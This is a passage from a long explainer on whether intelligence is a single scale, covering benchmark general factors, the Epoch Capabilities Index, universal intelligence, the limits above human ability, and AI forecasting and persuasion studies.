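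The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 66% and 75% come from factor analysis and the others from principal component analysis. Studies also disagree on the number of factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three rather than one across 29 models, and called them reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as a sign that the benchmarks don't yet cover enough kinds of ability. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people.

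A strong general factor also doesn't imply high ability. The models Ilić and Gignac tested answered fewer than half the questions correctly on average, yet their scores had a stronger common factor than people's do. The factor shows that these models can be ranked against each other fairly consistently on tests of this kind, but not how any of them compares with a human.

### Why the scores rise together

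Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a language model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that such comparisons can produce high correlations even between benchmarks on which current models differ.

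Krakauer corrected for release date by fitting a straight line to the scores on each benchmark against date and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. The average correlation between benchmarks was then 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the common factor therefore remained. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, so removing the effect of release date doesn't remove the effect of scale.

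Scale explains a good deal. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The gains were largest up to about 10 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of similar models, the main component rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. The models also learn from much the same internet text, which could make their strengths and weaknesses more alike.

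Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why spending more improves so many scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Cars show how separate qualities can produce a common factor. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, engines and seats than cheap ones, even though improving the brakes doesn't improve the seats.

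The difference matters for the order claim. In a deep world, a model that ranks higher on today's benchmarks should also do better on tasks nobody has tested. In a contingent world, it should do better only on tasks its developers worked on, and they would have to work on each improvement separately.

Some evidence supports the contingent explanation. Epoch AI found a weaker second component, and models that scored high on it did well at long computer tasks but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on that kind of computer work, and this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one kind of training improved everything.

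This evidence is weak, as Epoch AI admits, because the component is only borderline significant and specialised training might still help with other tasks. A better test would be whether scores on a task unlike anything in the models' training followed the common factor. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on.

Krakauer argues that the common factor has begun to weaken as developers specialise. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. However, each group contained only seven models, and a statistical test found no significant second factor in either. He also found that most of the correlations left after removing the common factor were negative, averaging −0.24, and took this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another.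 But removing the common factor would produce an average of about −0.25 even without such trade-offs, because when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to it, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the common factor to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It has to handle many missing results, because developers stop using easy benchmarks and old models were never tested on new ones. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

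Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model's capability to its score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. This is the chess rating formula with a benchmark as the opponent, except that each benchmark has its own slope.

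The formula allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one and model B scores 73%, which puts B 10 points above A. On the harder one, B scores 50% and model C scores 73%, so C is 10 points above B and 20 above A. Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, looking for values that fit all the scores.

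The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are weak evidence of how capable the model is. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

Epoch AI says that a gain from 100 to 110 on the ECI should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that this spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. The ECI is therefore better evidence about which of two AI models is ahead than about the relative sizes of the gaps on a ladder.

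Ho and colleagues write that a single number can't capture everything a model can do. They used one because it was simple, and it predicted most scores well. Its errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows that a model's ability in a particular domain can differ from its general score. A model with an ECI of 155 may perform like one with 160 on mathematics benchmarks, but less well on others. The general index also includes hardly any tests of computer hacking, so the general score alone is of little use for judging the risk of cyberattacks. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to calculate a separate score for hacking.

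### Putting people on the same index

The ECI compares models with each other. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds people to the data, from the average person to committees of experts, and finds that one index can't fit both people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark, but even skilled people from outside the field get only 22% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, which is slightly worse than guessing. Many models do better on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI, so an index that ranks either benchmark as harder will be wrong about one of the two groups.

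The analysis therefore gives each person and model four scores. With data up to late August 2026, the main results were:

- in scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models were above every group of people, including committees of experts;
- in fluid intelligence, which mostly means abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts;
- in agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks done on a computer, they had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist;
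- in older question-answering tests, people were ahead, but nobody had tried the newest models on them.

AI models' lead over experts in science comes partly from the breadth of the questions. On a chemistry benchmark, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%, but questions that range across a whole field give a large advantage to a model trained on a wide range of text. That advantage may not extend to doing research in one part of the field.

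The positions of the human groups are also uncertain. The data cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and without extra assumptions the calculation did not produce a single set of abilities. The analysts had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence. But the case for using more than one score is much stronger, because the reversal between puzzles and science questions is visible in the raw results.

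### A measure that covers every environment

All these measures depend on a set of tests that somebody chose. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this by including every possible test. They defined an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

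- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing actions on the basis of what has happened so far, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
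- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Simple environments therefore count most, but an agent has to do well in many of them to get a high score. The formula gives every agent one number, so it produces a complete ranking of humans, animals and machines. Nobody can calculate the number exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation that tests an agent on a random sample of short programs.

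A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language. Legg and Hutter's formula requires a reference machine, an idealised computer that defines the language. Suppose there are only two environments, and one agent earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while another earns the reverse. If the shortest programs for the environments are 3 and 6 bits long, the weights are 1/8 and 1/64, so the first agent scores 0.114 and the second 0.027. On a reference machine where the lengths are 6 and 3 bits, the agents' scores are swapped.

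A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can affect program length. Any program for one machine will run on another if we add a translator, so the lengths of the shortest programs on the two machines can't differ by more than the length of the translator. But with a translator of 1,000 bits, the weight of an environment can still change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any agent that a computer can run, however simple, there is a reference machine that puts its score as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest possible score on the machine that defines it, but a score close to the minimum on some other machine. Such results come from choosing a machine on which the shortest programs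 simulate environments that reward one particular way of behaving and give no further reward after any departure from it.

These machines are contrived, and simple, ordinary ones might agree on most of the comparisons people care about. But nobody has found a principled way to choose the right machine. One agent outranks another on every machine only if it does at least as well in every environment. Legg and Hutter's formula shows that a single scale of intelligence can be mathematically precise, but someone still has to choose how much weight each environment gets.

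### What no-free-lunch theorems imply

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known of the no-free-lunch theorems in 1997. It shows that every search method does equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem is given equal weight. People sometimes take this to mean that no mind can be more intelligent overall than another.

A small prediction problem illustrates the theorem. A predictor sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and guesses the third. One rule is to repeat the second digit, and another is to choose its opposite. Each rule is right for four of the eight possible sequences, so neither is better if all eight are equally likely. But if the third digit matches the second three times in four, the first rule is right 75% of the time and the second only 25%.

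The theorem therefore rules out a method that is better than all others in every conceivable world. A human can still be better than a mouse at solving problems in this one, where objects keep their shape and the sun rises every day. An agent that uses such regularities can be better at nearly everything anyone wants done, though it would do worse in other, hypothetical worlds.

### LeCun and Hassabis

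Two prominent AI researchers argued about this in public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but humans are highly specialised. They are good at dealing with the physical world and with each other, and bad at chess. In his view, they seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems beyond them.

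Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was plainly wrong and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

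LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He agreed that a trained person with endless pens and paper could compute anything, but thought people would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He supported this with a calculation about vision. If the optic nerve has a million fibres and each is either on or off, a visual task is a rule that gives a yes or no for every possible pattern. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) states, so it can carry out only a vanishingly small share of the rules.

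The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every physical system. A computer with a billion times as much memory would also carry out only a tiny share of the rules, and nearly all the rest are random lists of answers that nobody would want. By this standard, a mouse, Einstein and any future machine are all about equally specialised. Hassabis's standard doesn't separate them well either, since a cheap computer with unlimited memory and time can also compute anything computable. Neither argument gives the ladder a scale, because minds differ in how well they do with limited time and data.

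LeCun's later work is closer to that question. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, proposes replacing AGI as a goal with systems that can learn to surpass people at any important task people do, and can also learn useful tasks people can't do. The paper emphasizes how fast a system learns a new skill. Learning time can be measured in hours or days, so two systems can be compared on any given task, but the one that learns chemistry faster may be slower at learning to cook.

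## How far above the best humans performance could go

LeCun and Hassabis disagree about how specialised people are, but neither claims that the human brain is the best possible mind. The claim that minds far above the best human are possible needs more support than that, because the best possible mind might be only slightly better.

### Why humans are probably below the ceiling

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. A larger brain would have spread only if it helped our ancestors get enough extra food, or raise enough extra children, to make up for the extra energy it used. Selection for intelligence therefore stops when a further increase would reduce the number of descendants, which may happen far below the limit set by physics.

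Bostrom also argues that the first species to build a technological civilisation is likely to be close to the minimum intelligence needed for it. Culture changes much faster than genes, so a species that becomes just clever enough will build one before evolution can make it much cleverer. Only about 200 generations have lived since the invention of writing.

Humans could probably be somewhat more able than the best people alive today, even without a change in the basic design of the brain. In the invented example used earlier, the average person carries 100 harmful mutations, each of which reduces ability by 1%. The luckiest of eight billion people would then carry about 43, and someone with none would be about one and a half times as able as that person. The size of the gap depends on the invented numbers, but if everyone carries some mutations that reduce ability, even the most able person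 alive is less able than a human could be.

Machines also escape several limits of brains. *Plenty of Room Above Us* points out that nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, while a machine can send them about four million times as fast. A brain can't quickly do a calculation of more than about a hundred sequential steps. A computer can fill a building, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull. Programmers can inspect and edit a program, but people can barely observe how their own thinking works. A company can copy a trained system in minutes, while every new physicist needs decades of education.

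Faster signals also make larger machines practical. A signal moving at 75 metres per second takes two thousandths of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time, so the parts of a machine hundreds of kilometres across could exchange signals as quickly as the two sides of a brain do.

These facts about hardware make it very unlikely that the human brain is the best possible mind. But we can't infer from them whether, or by how much, a larger or faster one would do better at any given task, or whether speed can make up for poor thinking.

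Kelly asks what evidence we have that humans aren't the limit. He argues that every physical quantity known to science is finite, so intelligence must be too, and humans could be at or near the maximum. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best compromise for a primate looking for food were also the best mind that physics allows. A finite limit can also be very distant. The speed of light is about 24 million times the top speed of the fastest sprinter. The limit on intelligence may not be as remote, but its being finite is no reason to think it is close.

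AI could still stall near the human level because of how developers train it. Two writers, Tsvi and Abram, debate this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Abram had argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level, and Tsvi replied by pointing to AI's reliance on data that people produced. Abram accepted that this defeated his original argument, but thought newer training methods had raised the limit above what people can write. If people rate a model's answers, the limit becomes their ability to recognise a good answer, which is often greater than their ability to produce one. If a computer can check the answers, as it can for many problems in mathematics and programming, training no longer depends on human judgment.

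### Tasks with low ceilings

Greater intelligence improves performance only where there is room for improvement. In noughts and crosses, a child can learn to play without mistakes, and even the most intelligent machine can do no better than draw against that child.

Where machines have passed people, their lead varies widely by task. Am I Stronger Yet's *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* notes that computers beat us by a far greater margin at multiplication than at chess. It suggests that this is because chess contains complex strategic patterns, which human brains handle reasonably well, so a computer gains less from its speed.

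Some tasks have a low ceiling because the necessary information is missing. A burglar who knows nothing about a four-digit code has one chance in 10,000 of guessing it, even if the burglar is a genius. But an intelligent burglar might notice something others had overlooked, such as wear on four of the keys, which would leave at most 24 codes to try. It is therefore hard to know whether performance on a task has reached its ceiling, because people who see no useful evidence can't tell whether there is none or they have missed it.

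Predictions of chaotic systems are very hard to improve. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather twice as accurately would then extend a useful forecast by only two days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately would extend it by about twenty. Forecasts could always be improved, but each extra week would require measurements more than ten times as accurate.

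Other tasks depend on slow experiments. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no one can work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking, and that experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Even physicists a thousand times smarter, he says, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

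Kelly is right that a superintelligence could not cure cancer in an afternoon, but better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a company tests one drug at a time, each test takes two years, and one candidate in ten works. Finding a drug will take twenty years on average. If a better researcher chose candidates of which half worked, the average would fall to four years. Even a perfect researcher would still have to run one two-year test, so better thinking could make this search at most ten times as fast.

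Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares two kinds of AI, and the contrast shows how much the source of feedback matters. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and was better than any human after three hours of training. Work on Waymo's self-driving cars goes back about twenty years, because the company has to test every stage on real roads. Research may therefore take a long time to reach a high ceiling, even when reaching it is possible.

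### Two predictions of little room

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that many of the most important tasks leave little room to outperform people. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many areas have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because events are partly random, and that human performance in these areas is already close to that limit. They accept that chess is different, and that machines far outperform people there because speed is a large advantage.

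They predicted from this that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal that quotes both predictions, replies that we can't tell how random the world is from our own limited understanding of it. Its best example is protein structure. Predictions of how a protein folds had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, so the plateau was due to the methods people had, though it could have been mistaken for a natural limit.

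One breakthrough doesn't show that performance will rise past every plateau. Forecasting and persuasion are better tests, because Narayanan and Kapoor named them in advance.

### Forecasting in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran the most direct test of the first prediction. In four successive quarters, it matched a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, against a team of the best AI systems on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's summary of its research, gives the scores. A negative score means the AI team did worse than the Pros.

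| Quarter | AI team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The AI team lost every time, although its loss in late 2024 was small enough to be due to chance. The gap did not appear to narrow over that year. Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead in February and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

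Some researchers had claimed that AI matched superforecasters, but they had tested it on questions whose answers were already known. Metaculus distrusts such tests because the answers may have been in a model's training data or turned up in a search, so a fair test has to use events that haven't happened yet.

AI has since done much better on questions of that kind. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, meaning that the institute found no statistically significant difference between them, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second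 and fifth. The best systems come from small companies that combine several language models, which research different parts of a question and then debate the answer.

A tournament win is weaker evidence than it seems. Telling the Future, whose author works with one of these companies, compares the recent results to exhibition matches because they were not strict head-to-head contests. When many AIs enter, the winner may also owe its place partly to luck. The ForecastBench result, however, may understate AI performance. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the benchmark compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members, so a model that equals it is probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone.

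Some developers also point to their profits on prediction markets, where people bet on events. One turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a market called Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times, which ranked his return the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. With so many people betting, someone was bound to do extremely well, so one fortune is weak evidence of skill. The forecasting company FutureSearch gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September. That return is much smaller, but it came from a whole portfolio of bets.

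Standard questions are also easier for AI than some others. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as whether a Democratic victory would make a stock market crash more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that the experts consulted in 2026 thought it was still behind top superforecasters.

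Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. It compared AI with teams of trained people using tools, and nobody has published a recent contest between such a team and the best AI. Parity is also consistent with both sides of the argument, since AI should level off about here if people are near the limit and soon pull ahead if they aren't.

### How predictable is the world?

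In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather and expects AI to level off when it is only slightly superhuman at it. In 2010, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on American sports and film takings.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, shows how chance can create such a limit. It is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the best available evidence gives an event a probability *p*, even a perfect forecaster will score *p* × (1 − *p*) on average. When the better team has a 60% chance of winning, that comes to 0.24, barely better than always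 saying 50%. For an event with a 95% chance, it comes to about 0.05.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that sport is an unusually bad guide. Leagues use rules such as salary caps to keep teams evenly matched, because fewer people would watch a contest with a predictable winner. In the sports data, prediction markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.04 on the Brier score. On Metaculus, where many questions concern world politics, professional forecasters beat the same baseline by 0.13. This shows that politics is more predictable than sport, but it doesn't show that AI could predict much more than the professionals already do. It could equally mean that they have already found most of what anyone can know.

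In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander tries to estimate by analogy how much room for improvement remains. He uses a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team between 40 and 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. The last column below shows the average probability the AI would have given to an event that later happens, if a hypothetical market gave it 50%.

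| Assumed gain over the best humans | AI's highest score | AI's average probability |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the gain from simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| As large as the gain from professionals to the best human team | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the gain from chess champions to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

The chess figure is based on the head start that programs can now give top players, which is about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three and converts it to the forecasting scale. These are rough analogies, and he admits to guessing some of the inputs, but he still puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

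An average of 54%, the lowest estimate in the table, is more impressive than it sounds. Suppose an AI looks at many markets priced at 50%, gives half of the events a 64% chance and the other half a 36% chance, and is right about those chances. Among the events that happen, it will have given 64% to 64% of them and 36% to the rest, which averages 54%. If it bet only on the events it rated at 64%, at the market's price, it would make an average profit of 28%.

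Reeves thinks the forecasting test matters less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. He regards forecasting as an exception, like Candy Land, a children's board game in which players make no decisions. No machine could be better at Candy Land than a toddler, but nobody would conclude from this that superintelligence is impossible. He expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" at most other things. Programming and mathematics fit his view better than theirs, but we can't infer what most tasks are like from a few striking cases.

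### Persuasion in 2026

The evidence on persuasion comes from a larger and better-controlled study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which included four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to increase their agreement. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral instead.

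The human persuaders had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000 for all but the randomly chosen group. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose which proposals everyone would argue for.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Increase in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
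| Best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | about 8 more hours, with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI beat every group. During their coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which may have been chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than luck would explain.

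Much of the AI's lead came from the amount it could write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so false claims may account for part of the AI's success.

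In the remaining experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

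These results suggest that trained people are not near the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. But they don't test exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. People lose nothing by changing an opinion about policy, and they often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus, so an experiment with a £1 bonus won't persuade them.

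*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. If the chatbots contributed, these cases show that AI can lead someone to act terribly against their own interests, but not that it is better at this than a skilled human manipulator. A direct comparison would require trying to persuade people to harm themselves, which no ethical researcher could do, so this part of the prediction may stay untested for a long time.

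### What more intelligence would cost

A high ceiling would matter less if nobody could afford to approach it. One argument from 2026 holds that intelligence rises only with the logarithm of effective compute, which is the computation used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It compares the way AI systems and people pass tests:

1. As AI improves, its score on a typical benchmark rises from below 10% to above 90% in about a year, following an S-shaped curve.
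2. Effective compute grows about tenfold each year, so passing a benchmark takes about one tenfold increase.
3. The chance that a person gets a particular IQ question right follows a similar curve. It rises from 10% to 90% over a range of about 50 IQ points.
4. One tenfold increase in effective compute is therefore worth about 50 IQ points.

The argument's proponent considers this a rough guess and would accept anything from 25 to 100 points. The choice makes a large difference.

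| IQ points per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases from IQ 100 to 1000 | Points from 25 tenfold increases |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36 | 625 |
| 50 | 18 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 9 | 2,500 |

On the middle estimate, an AI with an IQ of 1000 would need 18 tenfold increases beyond one with an IQ of 100. The proponent thinks better processors could supply about five before they reach the Landauer limit, the least heat a conventional computer must give off when it erases information. Better algorithms might supply another five. The other eight would have to come from building and powering a hundred million times as much hardware. Data centres use roughly 1% of the world's electricity, so this would take about a million times what the world now generates, more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

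The last column applies to machines that surround the sun and use all its energy. The proponent estimates that they could provide about 25 tenfold increases in computing power over today's AI chips. With an allowance for better algorithms, that estimate puts the highest IQ anyone could build in the solar system at around 2000.

The weakest step in the argument is the conversion from benchmarks to IQ. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions takes longer to pass than one whose questions are all equally hard, so the width of its curve depends partly on which questions its designers chose. Critics of the argument also objected that researchers don't publish benchmarks that AI has already mastered. AI's scores on actual IQ tests suggest slower progress. In one project, the best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. At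 that rate, an IQ of 1000 would take about fifty tenfold increases. The proponent considers the project's figure too low, because uneven abilities hold down an AI's total score.

Differences among people don't support the conversion either. On the middle estimate, a gap of 50 IQ points between two people corresponds to a tenfold difference in effective compute between two AIs, but human brains don't differ nearly that much in size. *scaling laws vs individual differences* points out that intelligence also depends on many other things, such as the insulation of nerve fibres and general health. The proponent suggests that some brains may learn more efficiently or devote more neurons to abstract thought. That is possible, but the human data would then show the effect of better design rather than more computation.

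IQ scores lose most of their meaning beyond the range of measured humans. The two main ways of scoring IQ tests agree from about 70 to 145. On a bell curve, an IQ of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to one person in about 10⁷⁸⁴. The proponent avoids this problem by defining the scale by the chance of answering questions correctly, which could in principle continue upwards. But extending the scale that far would require questions far too hard for any human and a way to space their difficulty. "IQ 1000" is therefore best read as a label for 18 tenfold increases in effective compute, and it doesn't correspond to any known set of abilities.

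Even the logarithmic trend may not hold over such a distance. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* measures a language model's accuracy by how well it predicts text, and finds that accuracy rises as the twentieth root of the computation used. A tenfold increase in computation then raises accuracy by 12%, and doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much computation. If the gains compound, three tenfold increases raise accuracy to 1.41 times its starting value. If each increase adds the same fixed amount, as a logarithm implies, the result is 1.37. That difference is hard to see in practice, but after 18 tenfold increases the figures are 7.9 and 3.2. Records that cover only a few tenfold increases therefore aren't enough to determine which curve will continue.

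### Steady gains from growing effort

The general pattern of diminishing returns is better supported than any of these exact figures, and people noticed it well before 2026. When Kelly asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability needs exponentially more computation and complexity, so new levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly concluded that only the effort was growing exponentially.

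François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, made a similar point about science in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Scientists already use their discoveries to make better tools for discovery, yet in his view science has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of researchers has grown exponentially. He also argued that a brain's surroundings limit what it can achieve, since most human ability depends on civilisation's accumulated knowledge and tools.

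Henrich's example of starving explorers supports Chollet's point that accumulated knowledge matters. But an AI trained on much of what people have written starts with far more of that knowledge than any one person could learn, and developers can connect it to the tools people use. The mind matters too, since chimps that grow up among people don't develop human abilities. Chollet's comparison with science is stronger and gives good reason to doubt that self-improvement will produce ever-faster gains, but it doesn't imply that performance will level off near the human level.

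Steady gains could still be enough to put people at a serious disadvantage. The proponent of the logarithm argument thinks that an AI with a lead of 100 IQ points could reliably defeat people if it could choose the kind of contest. On the argument's curves, if the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% over 50 points, then on a problem halfway between two minds 100 points apart, the more able one will succeed about 99% of the time and the other about 1%. At 50 points a year, AI would gain that lead in two years, without an intelligence explosion.

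This lead doesn't help in noughts and crosses, and it helps little in a contest that depends mostly on luck, money or physical force. It would also shrink if people had other AIs working for them. But an AI would need only one important kind of contest where it's possible to do sufficiently better than humans, and it could win without coming anywhere near the limits of physics.

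## Whether minds above the human level would differ in kind

Many readers of the ladder image conclude that we could not understand a superintelligence's thoughts even if it explained them. They reason that a superintelligence would stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees, and nobody can explain a skyscraper to a chimpanzee. This goes further than the claim that there is room above the human level, because a mind could be far better than ours at every task and still have thoughts that we could follow.

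### Urban's staircase

Tim Urban gave a popular version of the argument in the second part of his 2015 series on Wait But Why. He wrote that a chimp can become familiar with people and skyscrapers, but it sees anything as big as a skyscraper as part of nature. It can't build a skyscraper, and it can never understand that people built one.

Urban then put animals and people on a staircase and imagined a machine two steps above us. He wrote that its lead over us would be as vast as ours over chimps, so we could never comprehend what it could do, even if it tried to explain. He compared the gap between us and a machine near the top to the gap between ants and us. He was more cautious in a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, where he said only that we "might not even be able to understand" what a superintelligence had done.

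The argument assumes that equal steps have equal effects, which could be false even if someone found a unit that made the steps equal. At sea level, heating water from 95 °C to 105 °C turns it into steam, but another ten degrees just makes the steam hotter. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) sees the step from chimps to modern humans as a change that can happen only once, a "zero-to-one difference". He discusses symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations. A mind that already has both can improve them but can't acquire them for the first time again. There could still be other thresholds higher up, just as enough heat turns steam into plasma.

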